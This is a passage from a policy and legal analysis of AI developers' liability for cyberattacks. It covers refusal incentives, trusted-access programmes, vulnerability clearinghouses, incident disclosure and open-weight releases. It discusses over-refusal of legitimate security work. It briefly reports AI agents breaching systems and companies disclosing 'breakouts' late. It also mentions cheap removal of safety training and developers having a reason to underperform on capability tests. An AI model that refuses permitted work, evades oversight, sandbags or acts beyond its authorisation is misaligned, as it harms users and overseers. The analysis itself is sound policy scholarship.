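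A developer can also limit help without refusing it. Ramakrishnan reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. An honest user still gets an answer, but it may not be good enough to find the flaw.

### Why a developer that pays for misuse will refuse too much

Suppose a developer receives many requests of one kind, such as requests to check whether a piece of code can be broken into. Let *s* be the share that comes from attackers, *H* the average harm from answering an attacker and *B* the average harm that an honest answer prevents. Answering benefits the public when

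(1 − *s*) × *B* > *s* × *H*

A strictly liable developer answers only if its profit on each request is greater than *s* × *H*, the harm it expects to pay for. *B* doesn't affect its decision, because nobody pays it for preventing attacks.

If *H* is $20,000 and *B* is $100, the public gains from an answer as long as attackers send fewer than about 1 in 200 of the requests. A developer that makes $2 on each request would refuse once attackers sent more than 1 in 10,000. If attackers sent 1 in 1,000, the developer would refuse 999 honest requests to stop one attack, and the public would be worse off.

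Negligence law lets a jury count *B*, which is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring it. But a jury in the town's case would hear from the residents who lost their water, and not from people who kept theirs because a model had helped an engineer in time. Developers would therefore still lean towards refusing, though less than under strict liability. Competition gives them a reason to refuse less, since a customer whose honest requests keep being refused can buy from someone else.

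The developer could narrow the gap in two ways without a change in the law. It could charge more for security work. At a profit of $25 a request, it would answer as long as fewer than 1 in 800 requests came from attackers. It could also check who is asking. If checks cut the attackers' share from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000, the expected harm would fall to $1 a request, which the $2 profit would cover. Security companies can easily pay the higher price and pass the checks, but a volunteer maintainer earns nothing from the work and may not want to send identity documents to an AI company.

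### What refusals have cost defenders so far

The evidence that refusals hinder defenders is mostly complaints. Surnow reports that prominent security researchers think guardrails have made public models nearly useless to them, but gives no figures and no example of a refusal delaying a repair. Refusals may also hurt incident responders, who work out what an intruder has done while the intrusion is still going on, because a utility that loses its pumps on a Saturday night cannot wait until Monday for a developer to approve its account.

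In *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), researchers at Meta proposed measuring the problem by counting how often models refuse borderline but harmless security requests. Many of the models they tested answered most of these requests while still rejecting most unsafe ones. Those models were far weaker at hacking than today's, and their makers had less reason to restrict them. OpenAI's refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra covers only forbidden requests, so it does not show how many legitimate ones the model refuses.

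Lawsuits probably explain little of AI developers' current caution. No court has yet made a developer pay for a customer's cyberattack, and developers have other reasons to be cautious, including their reputations and government pressure. Liability for misuse would add to restrictions that researchers already find too tight.

### Access for selected defenders

Developers can avoid some of this trade-off by giving their strongest models to people they trust. Ramakrishnan uses "structured release" to mean giving different users different levels of access, and "staged release" to mean giving some users a model before others.

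Anthropic did both with Project Glasswing, which it announced in April 2026 alongside Claude Mythos Preview. According to Surnow, only about 50 critical-infrastructure organisations could use Mythos in the first two months. Anthropic then widened the group to about 200, mostly multinational companies. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, announced two months before Glasswing, is open to more people. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can request access for a whole team, and some researchers can apply to an invitation-only programme.

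Anthropic reported that Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws within a month of the release, and that large technology companies were finding previously unknown flaws five to ten times as fast as before. These are the developer's own figures, and they count flaws found rather than fixed. They are still strong evidence that keeping such a model from everyone would have left a lot of dangerous code in place.

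Small organisations were left out. Even if all 200 members had been water utilities, only about one in 750 American public water systems would have had access. Surnow expects small firms to remain excluded because Anthropic chose members partly for their strong security. He also doubts that small firms could afford the computing and staff. The White House tried to ban foreign firms from using Mythos, and Surnow reports that an abrupt letter from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau forced Anthropic to broadly cut off access to two later models.

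Exclusion matters less for software that everybody uses. When a large company finds a flaw in its own operating system and issues a patch, even the smallest utility can install it. But only a few hundred utilities use the town's remote-access product, and no Glasswing member is likely to examine it. The product's seller and the library's maintainer, rather than the utility, most need a strong model in that case. Few open-source projects have a foundation like PHP's to arrange access for them.

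Surnow suggests that developers or trusted third parties could scan small customers' networks for them without handing over the model. This would suit a utility with no security staff. It would work even better one step up the supply chain, where a $200,000 model-assisted review of the remote-access product would cost $500 for each of the 400 utilities it protected.

Restricting access to selected members also doesn't completely keep a model out of the wrong hands. Surnow notes reports of unauthorised use of Mythos despite the heavy restrictions. If a member's employee sold access to an attacker, a court applying negligence would have to ask whether the developer had vetted and monitored the member properly. A developer that had applied sensible checks could defend itself, so it could admit a volunteer maintainer with a good record. Strict liability would make the developer pay in any case,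 which would encourage it to admit only the largest and richest organisations.

Governments can also give defenders early access to new models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and certain infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Under the American electricity grid's rules, an operator can take 70 days to act on a new patch, so a flaw found on the first day of early access could still be unpatched when the model was released. Ninety days would have covered that cycle, but it would also have kept the model from every other defender for two more months.

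### Whether anyone can fix what the models find

If 50 organisations found 10,000 flaws in a month, they found 200 each on average. Suppose an engineer needs two days to confirm a flaw, repair it and test the repair. Each organisation would need 20 full-time engineers for a month to clear one month's findings. A large software company could manage that, but a small seller with six programmers would fall further behind every month.

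The law firm Wiley warns in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that there may be more flaws than available resources can repair, and that organisations cannot realistically investigate every one. Nick Andersen, the acting director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference in August 2026. Neither compares the number of flaws found with the number fixed over time. In the best-documented case, PHP, a shortage of people and slow decisions seem to delay repairs more than a shortage of discoveries does.

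CISA has told federal civilian agencies to prioritize flaws that attackers can readily exploit. Tech Jack Solutions, a less authoritative source, reports a three-day deadline for the most dangerous ones, compared with the two weeks CISA set in 2021. Courts should apply the same priorities when judging a utility or seller. A utility that fixed its internet-facing system in three days and left 40 minor flaws for later made a reasonable choice, even if an attacker eventually used one of the 40. Otherwise every extra flaw a model reports could lead to another lawsuit, and a small operator would have good reason not to run the model.

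### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The June order also led to Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for flaws that AI models discover. The White House said in July that it would formally bring AI developers together with providers of essential services, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run Gold Eagle together, and participation is voluntary.

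According to Wiley, developers and infrastructure operators send Gold Eagle flaws that AI tools have found. Gold Eagle checks that the flaws are real, removes duplicates, prioritises them, and uses CISA's existing system for confidential reports to pass them to whoever can fix them. It also tries to stop several organisations from scanning the same software, and it helps distribute patches. Organisations must still report actual attacks through other channels.

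This would reduce the large number of poor reports that PHP's security team receives. A maintainer who received one checked report instead of eight unchecked ones would save days of work. Gold Eagle could also have pressed the town's supplier to include the library's fix in its product sooner. But it cannot write the fix for a volunteer or install the patch at the utility, and those are the steps small organisations lack people to do.

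Gold Eagle may also be short of staff. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reports that the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and that the White House has proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the government's personnel office to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists, which may replace some of the lost staff. The president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, does not include CISA. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that this could hamper its work with infrastructure operators.

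A developer might also hesitate to give the government a list of unrepaired flaws. The Department of War includes the National Security Agency, which both uses software flaws for spying and helps fix them. The list would also be valuable to any foreign state that stole it.

### Lawsuits and what companies reveal

Clearinghouses can share only what someone has found and is willing to report. Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability but thinks the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their models' risks and disclosing what they find. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies heavily on developers to discover those risks.

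OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly supports his argument and partly counts against it. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that attributed the Hugging Face breach to a systemic failure of alignment and security and traced the agents' behaviour back to May. The admission was damaging, and LASST sued the company less than five weeks later. OpenAI's lawyers must have known that such a report could help a claimant, but Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public, so OpenAI could not expect silence to protect it.

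Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known about the Medicare breach, and the company was much slower to report it. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the Express Tribune, reports that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Fear of lawsuits would explain such delays, but so would embarrassment or, as with the Medicare breach, failure to notice, so the pattern doesn't show that lawsuits are the reason.

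A developer can save money by concealing damage its agent has caused. Suppose the agent has damaged a utility that has not learned what happened and whose claim would be worth $10 million. If the developer reports the incident, it pays $10 million. If it says nothing and there is a 20 per cent chance that outsiders find out, it expects to pay $2 million. A penalty for concealment would have to exceed $40 million to make reporting cheaper, far above the $1 million cap in California's AI safety law.

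Raising the chance of discovery is far more effective. If outsiders would uncover nine incidents in ten, a penalty of about $1.1 million would be enough.

### Demanding reports and rewarding them

The US government has tried threats and leniency within five weeks of each other. On 9 October, after a breach at Anthropic, the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure and warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". Eastland notes that the Force did not specify the consequences.

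On 12 November the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, calls the proposal a turnaround and quotes an unnamed official who said that earlier standards for acting on cyber incidents might have a "chilling effect" on information sharing. According to The Express Tribune, officials also discussed progress on national standards for developers' incident reports and letting infrastructure operators report flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

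The two positions could work together if the government penalized companies for not reporting and treated those that did report more leniently. So far it has not specified the penalty or the conditions for leniency. Leniency from regulators would also leave the larger incentive to stay silent. In the example above, waiving a fine would not persuade the developer to report, because the $10 million claim would remain. Hawley and Murphy's bill would move away from leniency by adding criminal penalties.

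The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already shields companies from lawsuits over sharing data on attacks, monitoring their own networks and using defensive measures. It also protects competitors that cooperate on security from antitrust claims, and keeps what they share confidential. It does not cover the carelessness that let an attacker in, so the town's residents could still sue a seller that had reported its flaw. Wiley advises companies to check whether their use of Gold Eagle qualifies for these protections.

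The act was due to expire at the end of September 2026. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a temporary extension runs out in December and that 35 industry groups have asked Congress to renew the protections. Repeated short extensions are a poor way to encourage candour, since a lawyer who doubts that the protections will exist next month will advise a client to say less.

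It also matters who receives the reports. American aviation has handled this well since 1976. Pilots report mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who report within ten days, unless the mistake was deliberate or criminal or led to an accident. The United States has no equally neutral recipient for AI reports. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. Companies might fear that their reports would be used against them politically, and the public might fear that officials would bury reports about favoured companies.

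### Outsiders who look for flaws

Independent researchers make hidden incidents and flaws more likely to come to light, but some of their work resembles hacking. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no general exception for people who mean well. Since May 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning testing designed to avoid harm and used mainly to improve security. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

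Developers' terms of use usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which also hinders researchers who study AI models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. The promise not to close accounts matters more in practice, because a developer can close an account in seconds and rarely needs to go to court.

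Protection for researchers needs limits. A researcher who uses an agent to test a copy of the town's remote-access product on their own computer endangers nobody, but running the same test on the utility's working pumps could cut off the water by accident, so the researcher should get the utility's permission first. Hawley and Murphy's bill on AI agents would be safer for defenders if it stated this distinction, because a security researcher who runs an agent is also one of its operators.

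### Rules that keep both care and candour

Suppose the developer discovers, a month after the attack on the town, that its staff ignored an alert about the attacker, and nobody outside the company knows. The choice of liability rule affects whether the developer reports this and whether it had a reason to read its alerts before the attack.

| Rule | Reason to take care | Reason to report | Residents' claim |
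| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A demand to disclose, with no stated penalty | Unchanged | Weak | Survives |
| Regulators waive fines for those who report | Slightly weaker | Slightly stronger | Survives |
| Immunity from all claims for those who report | Much weaker | Strong | Lost |
| Large penalty for concealment, and nobody can use the report itself in court | Unchanged | Strong, if the penalty exceeds what silence would save | Survives |

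Full immunity would produce the most reports, but it would let the developer cancel the residents' $5 million claim by filing one. The last rule is better. American law already treats air crashes in a similar way. Federal law bars victims from using the safety board's accident reports as evidence in a claim for damages, but they can still sue the airline and prove the same facts from its records. The rules of evidence in federal courts also bar claimants from using a company's later repairs to prove it was careless, so the residents could not use the developer's tighter monitoring after the attack for that purpose.

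Proof is the weak point, because the residents would have to find the ignored alert in the developer's records, and they would not know to look unless the government told them that a report existed. A sensible version would tell victims that a company had reported an incident affecting them, without sharing the company's analysis of what went wrong.

Reporting rules give a company no reason to look for trouble, because a developer that never reviews its old alerts has no findings to conceal. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulation before any harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral outside experts making sure that developers investigate their risks properly. Every developer would have to run the tests, so none would benefit from not knowing its risks. The accord that Trump signed with leading AI companies in the autumn endorses outside auditors, and on 3 December the task force met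 six of the companies to set safety deadlines under it, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company could stop answering an auditor's questions.

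## Effects on the open release of models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy elsewhere, and most of the precautions a careful developer takes with a hosted model stop working. For example, an auditor can check whether a developer reads its alerts, but the developer gets alerts only from models it runs itself.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

If the town's attacker had downloaded a model instead of buying a coding agent, the developer would have had no requests to refuse, no account to close and no log to show a court. Ramakrishnan describes publishing weights as irreversibly giving the world everything a model can do, including whatever further training can bring out. He cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, one of Meta's published models, for less than $200. Other researchers are working on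 safeguards that would survive this kind of tampering, so far without success.

Developers who release a model openly also lose the chance to fix problems they missed. Testing beforehand can't reveal everything, because people often discover how to get the most out of a model only after its release. A company that hosts its model can add a safeguard the same day it finds a problem, whereas attackers will keep the old version of a published model even if the company releases a safer one.

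A developer that releases a model as a free download also can't raise its price to cover the harm. Publishing the model may win customers for the developer's paid service, but other companies can host the same model and compete with that service. Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all of the harm when they collect only part of the benefit. This objection is therefore strongest for open release.

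### What everyone else gains

A volunteer maintainer can use a downloaded model without sending identity documents to an AI company, and a software seller can examine its own code without showing it to anyone. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI makes this argument for its Kimi models and also mentions older systems that get little attention. CISA similarly said in 2024 that security experts generally think publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often get the tools anyway. But most of those tools needed a skilled user, and a model supplies some of the skill. Ramakrishnan considers it an open question whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

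The size of some open models limits how much small organisations benefit from their release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, almost ninety times what a laptop with 16 gigabytes has. A small utility would have to rent computers to run the model. Most criminals would also have to rent computers or steal the capacity, and a rented server leaves a trail that a laptop does not.

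Open release also has benefits outside security. Researchers who study how models work internally usually need the weights, and without open models only staff at a few companies could do much of this work. Ramakrishnan adds that open models can keep those companies from controlling the technology. A court that considered only the attack before it would overlook these benefits.

### How far open models trail closed ones

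In July, CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which is built on known browser flaws. It scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, which the two institutes had considered the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

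The scores overstate how far open models lag behind for criminal use. K3 helped with attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models outscored it with their safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. An attacker may get more done with a weaker model that never refuses than with a stronger one that often does.

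The gap also seems to be closing. In August another Chinese company, Z.ai, considered its new GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Two weeks is enough for some useful testing, but downloaders could try to remove any control that Z.ai built into the weights, so the delay would have done more good if defenders had used the model in the meantime.

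### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with extensive further training, and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during this training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security exercises among its training tasks. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

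The company then measured the difference with a test that gives a model three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel into a working attack.

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Cutting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, according to Moonshot figures that Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The released model was still far more dangerous than its predecessor. Repeated attempts would recover much of the lost capability. If all tasks were equally hard and each attempt independent, an attacker who made five attempts with the released model would succeed more often than one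 who made three with the unreduced version. In practice some tasks are much harder than others, so extra attempts would help less than that.

The precaution seems to have done little harm to the model's other skills. On a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It did hurt defenders, since a maintainer checking a library loses the same skill as an attacker. Someone with the right data could also try to train the skill back in, which is harder than removing a refusal but may not be very hard. Ramakrishnan notes that a little extra training often improves a model's performance on a particular task considerably.

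To judge the misuse risk of publishing a model's weights, a developer should ask how far the model exceeds those people can already download. Closed models are the wrong comparison because they come with refusals, monitoring and accounts that their developers can close. Moonshot said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It would have had a stronger case if it had compared K3.1 Pro with open models, because DeepSeek's open model already scored higher.

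### Liability for an unreasonable decision to publish

The simplest rule would end a developer's liability when it publishes the weights. Volunteers and universities could then release models without fear of financial ruin. But a company could also escape liability for a dangerous model by giving it away, and it would have no legal reason to test the model first. Moonshot and Z.ai took precautions without a clear threat of liability, but other developers might not.

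Under negligence law, a court could examine the decision to publish a model. Ramakrishnan expects that once many models can both attack and defend, publishing another such model will often be right, because it adds little to what attackers can do and may help defenders a lot. Before publishing, a careful developer would consider leaving out dangerous training data. It would also test a copy of the model with the safeguards removed, since attackers will remove them, and compare that copy with the best models already available for download. Moonshot's published figures make it harder for other developers to argue that such a comparison is impractical.

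The usual test of causation works badly for these precautions because it requires residents to show that the developer's omission probably made the difference. If a developer skipped the data removal, and its model succeeded against the town 90.5 per cent of the time instead of 81, the omission would explain only about one successful attack in ten. The residents could not meet the test, and neither could those of any other town attacked in the same way. A developer could therefore skip the step every time and never pay damages, even though taking it would have spared about one town in ten.

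The result changes if the residents challenge the decision to publish the model at all. Treat the scores as chances of success and suppose that K3, at 33.3 per cent, was the best alternative an attacker could download. Publishing a model that succeeds 81 per cent of the time would then account for 59 per cent of its successes, enough to pass the test. If DeepSeek's model was already available, publishing the new model would account for none of them. Negligence liability would therefore fall mainly on the first developer to publish a model well ahead of the others, and that is also the release that needs the most thought.

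### Liability above a threshold

The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would keep a frontier developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes from any copy of its model for five years after release. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for lasting responsibility. It notes that nuclear operators stay liable for harm that other people cause if the operators' security was inadequate, and argues that AI companies should likewise answer for misuse of their systems. But a developer that publishes weights has deliberately given up control, while a nuclear operator can keep guarding its reactor. The nuclear comparison also depends on inadequate security, so it fits negligence better than strict liability.

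Any such rule needs a threshold, and computing power is the easiest to check because a developer knows before a training run how many operations it will take. But the number of operations is a poor guide to hacking ability. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3, and the newer model solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's tasks. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one. A threshold based on a hacking test would track the danger more closely, but it would give developers a reason to do badly on the test, and somebody would have to keep the test up to date. Ramakrishnan doubts that lawmakers can draw a clear line between dangerous and ordinary skills, since finding flaws in simple code differs only by degree from finding them in complicated code.

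The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches for its regulatory duties. It sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and also lets the European Commission designate other models as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as test results, autonomy and the number of business users. A liability statute could do the same, but developers would be less certain which models it covered.

### When responsibility passes to whoever modifies the model

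Many people who alter open models do so honestly. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis as a result. He thinks the university should pay, and the developer should pay only if it had some reason to expect carelessness. Courts have treated suppliers of parts similarly. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), the California Supreme Court refused to hold makers of pumps and valves liable for asbestos in parts that other companies had made.

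The law then has to specify how large a change must be. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, place the possible changes on a scale. Writing a better prompt or connecting the model to a company's documents leaves the model unchanged. Further training changes its weights, and training a smaller model on its answers produces a new model.

Under the AI Act, someone who changes a model enough becomes its provider, the act's term for the party with a developer's duties. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts, set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵. Very few people who modify models come close to the threshold. For an ordinary model, the new provider's duties cover only the change it made.

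This threshold works much better for assigning paperwork than for dealing with misuse, since a criminal can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that computing. Hacker and Holweg would combine a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases a risk, which could catch dangerous changes that take little computing. California's vetoed SB 1047 would instead have left the original developer responsible for altered copies unless the modifier had used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

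Victims' claims in the EU will depend more on the product liability directive. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into use, counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want one definition for both laws, so that whoever becomes the new provider also becomes the new manufacturer. They also suggest keeping the original model and testing it alongside the altered one. If the original behaves well, the change is probably at fault.

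That method works for the university, but it would excuse the developer too easily when the user is an attacker. An original model that refuses every criminal request would pass even if someone could remove its safeguards for $200. The residents would argue that the model was defective from the start because its safeguards were so easy to remove. The developer would answer that nobody yet knows how to make better ones.

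### Which duties open models escape under the AI Act

The AI Act exempts some open models from part of its rules for general-purpose models, but not those that pose systemic risk.

| Duty | Ordinary open model | Open model with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documents for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Information for businesses that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| A representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
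| A policy on respecting copyright | Required | Required |
| A public summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Testing, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents | Does not apply | Required |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must also publish the weights under a free licence, and the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that limit commercial use. Moonshot published K3 under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, so K3 might not qualify. Given its size, it probably crossed the systemic-risk threshold anyway.

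Some of the remaining duties achieve less once the weights are public. A developer cannot report an incident involving a copy it cannot see, and guarding published weights against theft is pointless. Testing before release matters most, and the act keeps that duty for the models most likely to help an attacker.

### Suing a developer in another country

The strongest open models for hacking are Chinese, and an American court may have no power over their developers. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear an injured worker's claim against the British maker of a metal-cutting machine, because the company had not directed its business at that state. A developer that posts a model online for anyone in the world to download would likewise argue that it had not directed its business at the town's state. Jurisdiction is easier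 to establish for claims under a federal statute, because a federal court can sometimes count a foreign company's links with the entire country.

The AI LEAD Act, Durbin and Hawley's bill, would create such a claim. It would require foreign developers to name an American agent to receive lawsuits, and the Attorney General would keep a public register of these agents. A developer that did not name an agent could not deploy any system in the country, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the ban. Victims suing a Chinese developer could then avoid the slow process of delivering court papers through the Chinese government.

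An agent who accepts legal papers for a company does not have to pay the judgment. Chinese courts have enforced a few American commercial judgments since 2017, but the town's residents could not rely on that. A ban on deployment would threaten a company that earns money from American customers of its hosted service, but it would do little to one that only publishes files, because copies would stay on other people's computers and on websites abroad.

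The bill would make deployers liable in place of developers whom the court can't reach, so an American company that built a product on a Chinese open model could owe everything the developer would have owed, with little hope of recovering it. Many such companies would probably switch to a hosted American model. That would reduce careless deployment, but when an attacker runs a private copy, victims have no deployer to sue.

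The EU's product liability directive goes further than the AI LEAD Act's agent requirement. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, victims can claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. The representative that the AI Act requires would probably count. But few people will want that job if it means paying for the damage a model does, and if a developer ignores the requirement, victims will have no representative to claim from.

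### Whether liability would move open release abroad

Attackers can download a model from any country, so domestic liability reduces their options only if domestic developers publish the best open models. In 2026, Chinese companies published the open models that were strongest at hacking. If American developers stopped publishing theirs, most attackers would lose very little.

Defenders could also switch to Chinese models, but not all of them are allowed to. Several American states barred DeepSeek from government devices in 2025, and town-owned utilities may face similar rules that do not bind attackers. If only the United States imposed strict liability for open release, criminals could therefore keep nearly the same tools while some public services lost theirs. Ramakrishnan adds a geopolitical drawback, because countries that adopt American open models may also follow American standards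 for AI.

This is a prediction, since no developer seems to have paid damages for publishing weights. It also assumes that foreign developers will publish whatever they can, but recent Chinese policy suggests otherwise. In October China's government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. AsiaOne reports that the draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, they could restrict Chinese open models more than an American court could.

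A negligence rule would probably push fewer open releases abroad than strict liability would. A developer that tests its model and finds that it adds little to what people can already download could publish it without expecting to pay damages. Developers would be most likely to withhold models far stronger than those already available, and withholding such a model would protect people for as long as no foreign rival could match it.

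### The attack on the town with a downloaded model

Suppose the attacker downloaded an open-weight model, removed its safeguards and used it on rented computers to cut off the town's water. The rules would treat the developer very differently.

| Rule | What the developer owes the residents |
| --- | --- |
| No liability after release | Nothing |
| Liability for an unreasonable release | Something, if the model was well ahead of other downloadable ones and a careful developer would not have published it |
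| Strict liability above a threshold | Something, if the model was above the threshold and the attack caused a kind of harm the law covers |
| Responsibility passes to the modifier | Nothing, if removing the safeguards counts as a substantial change |

A rule that holds only the modifier of an open model liable makes sense when the modifier is a university, but very little when it is an attacker nobody can find. A statute that adopts this rule should therefore keep the developer liable for modifications that are cheap, foreseeable and dangerous.

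The company that rented out the computers might be the only business that dealt with the attacker. It could have checked the customer's identity, but it would normally see only that the machine was in use, not the instructions given to the model. The residents would have trouble showing that the company had been careless.

Suppose a jury puts 65 per cent of the blame on the attacker, 10 per cent on the developer, 15 per cent on the software seller and 10 per cent on the utility. How much of their $5 million the residents collect depends on whether a court can reach the developer.

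| | Each pays only its share | Attacker's share spread among the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer within reach | $1.75 million | $5 million: developer $1.43 million, seller $2.14 million, utility $1.43 million |
| Developer out of reach | $1.25 million | $5 million: seller $3 million, utility $2 million |

Under joint and several liability, the residents lose nothing when the developer is abroad, but the seller and the utility together pay $1.43 million more. This is hard on them, since they shared only a quarter of the blame, but it gives them a stronger reason to ship and install patches promptly, which protects against attacks using any model an attacker might download.
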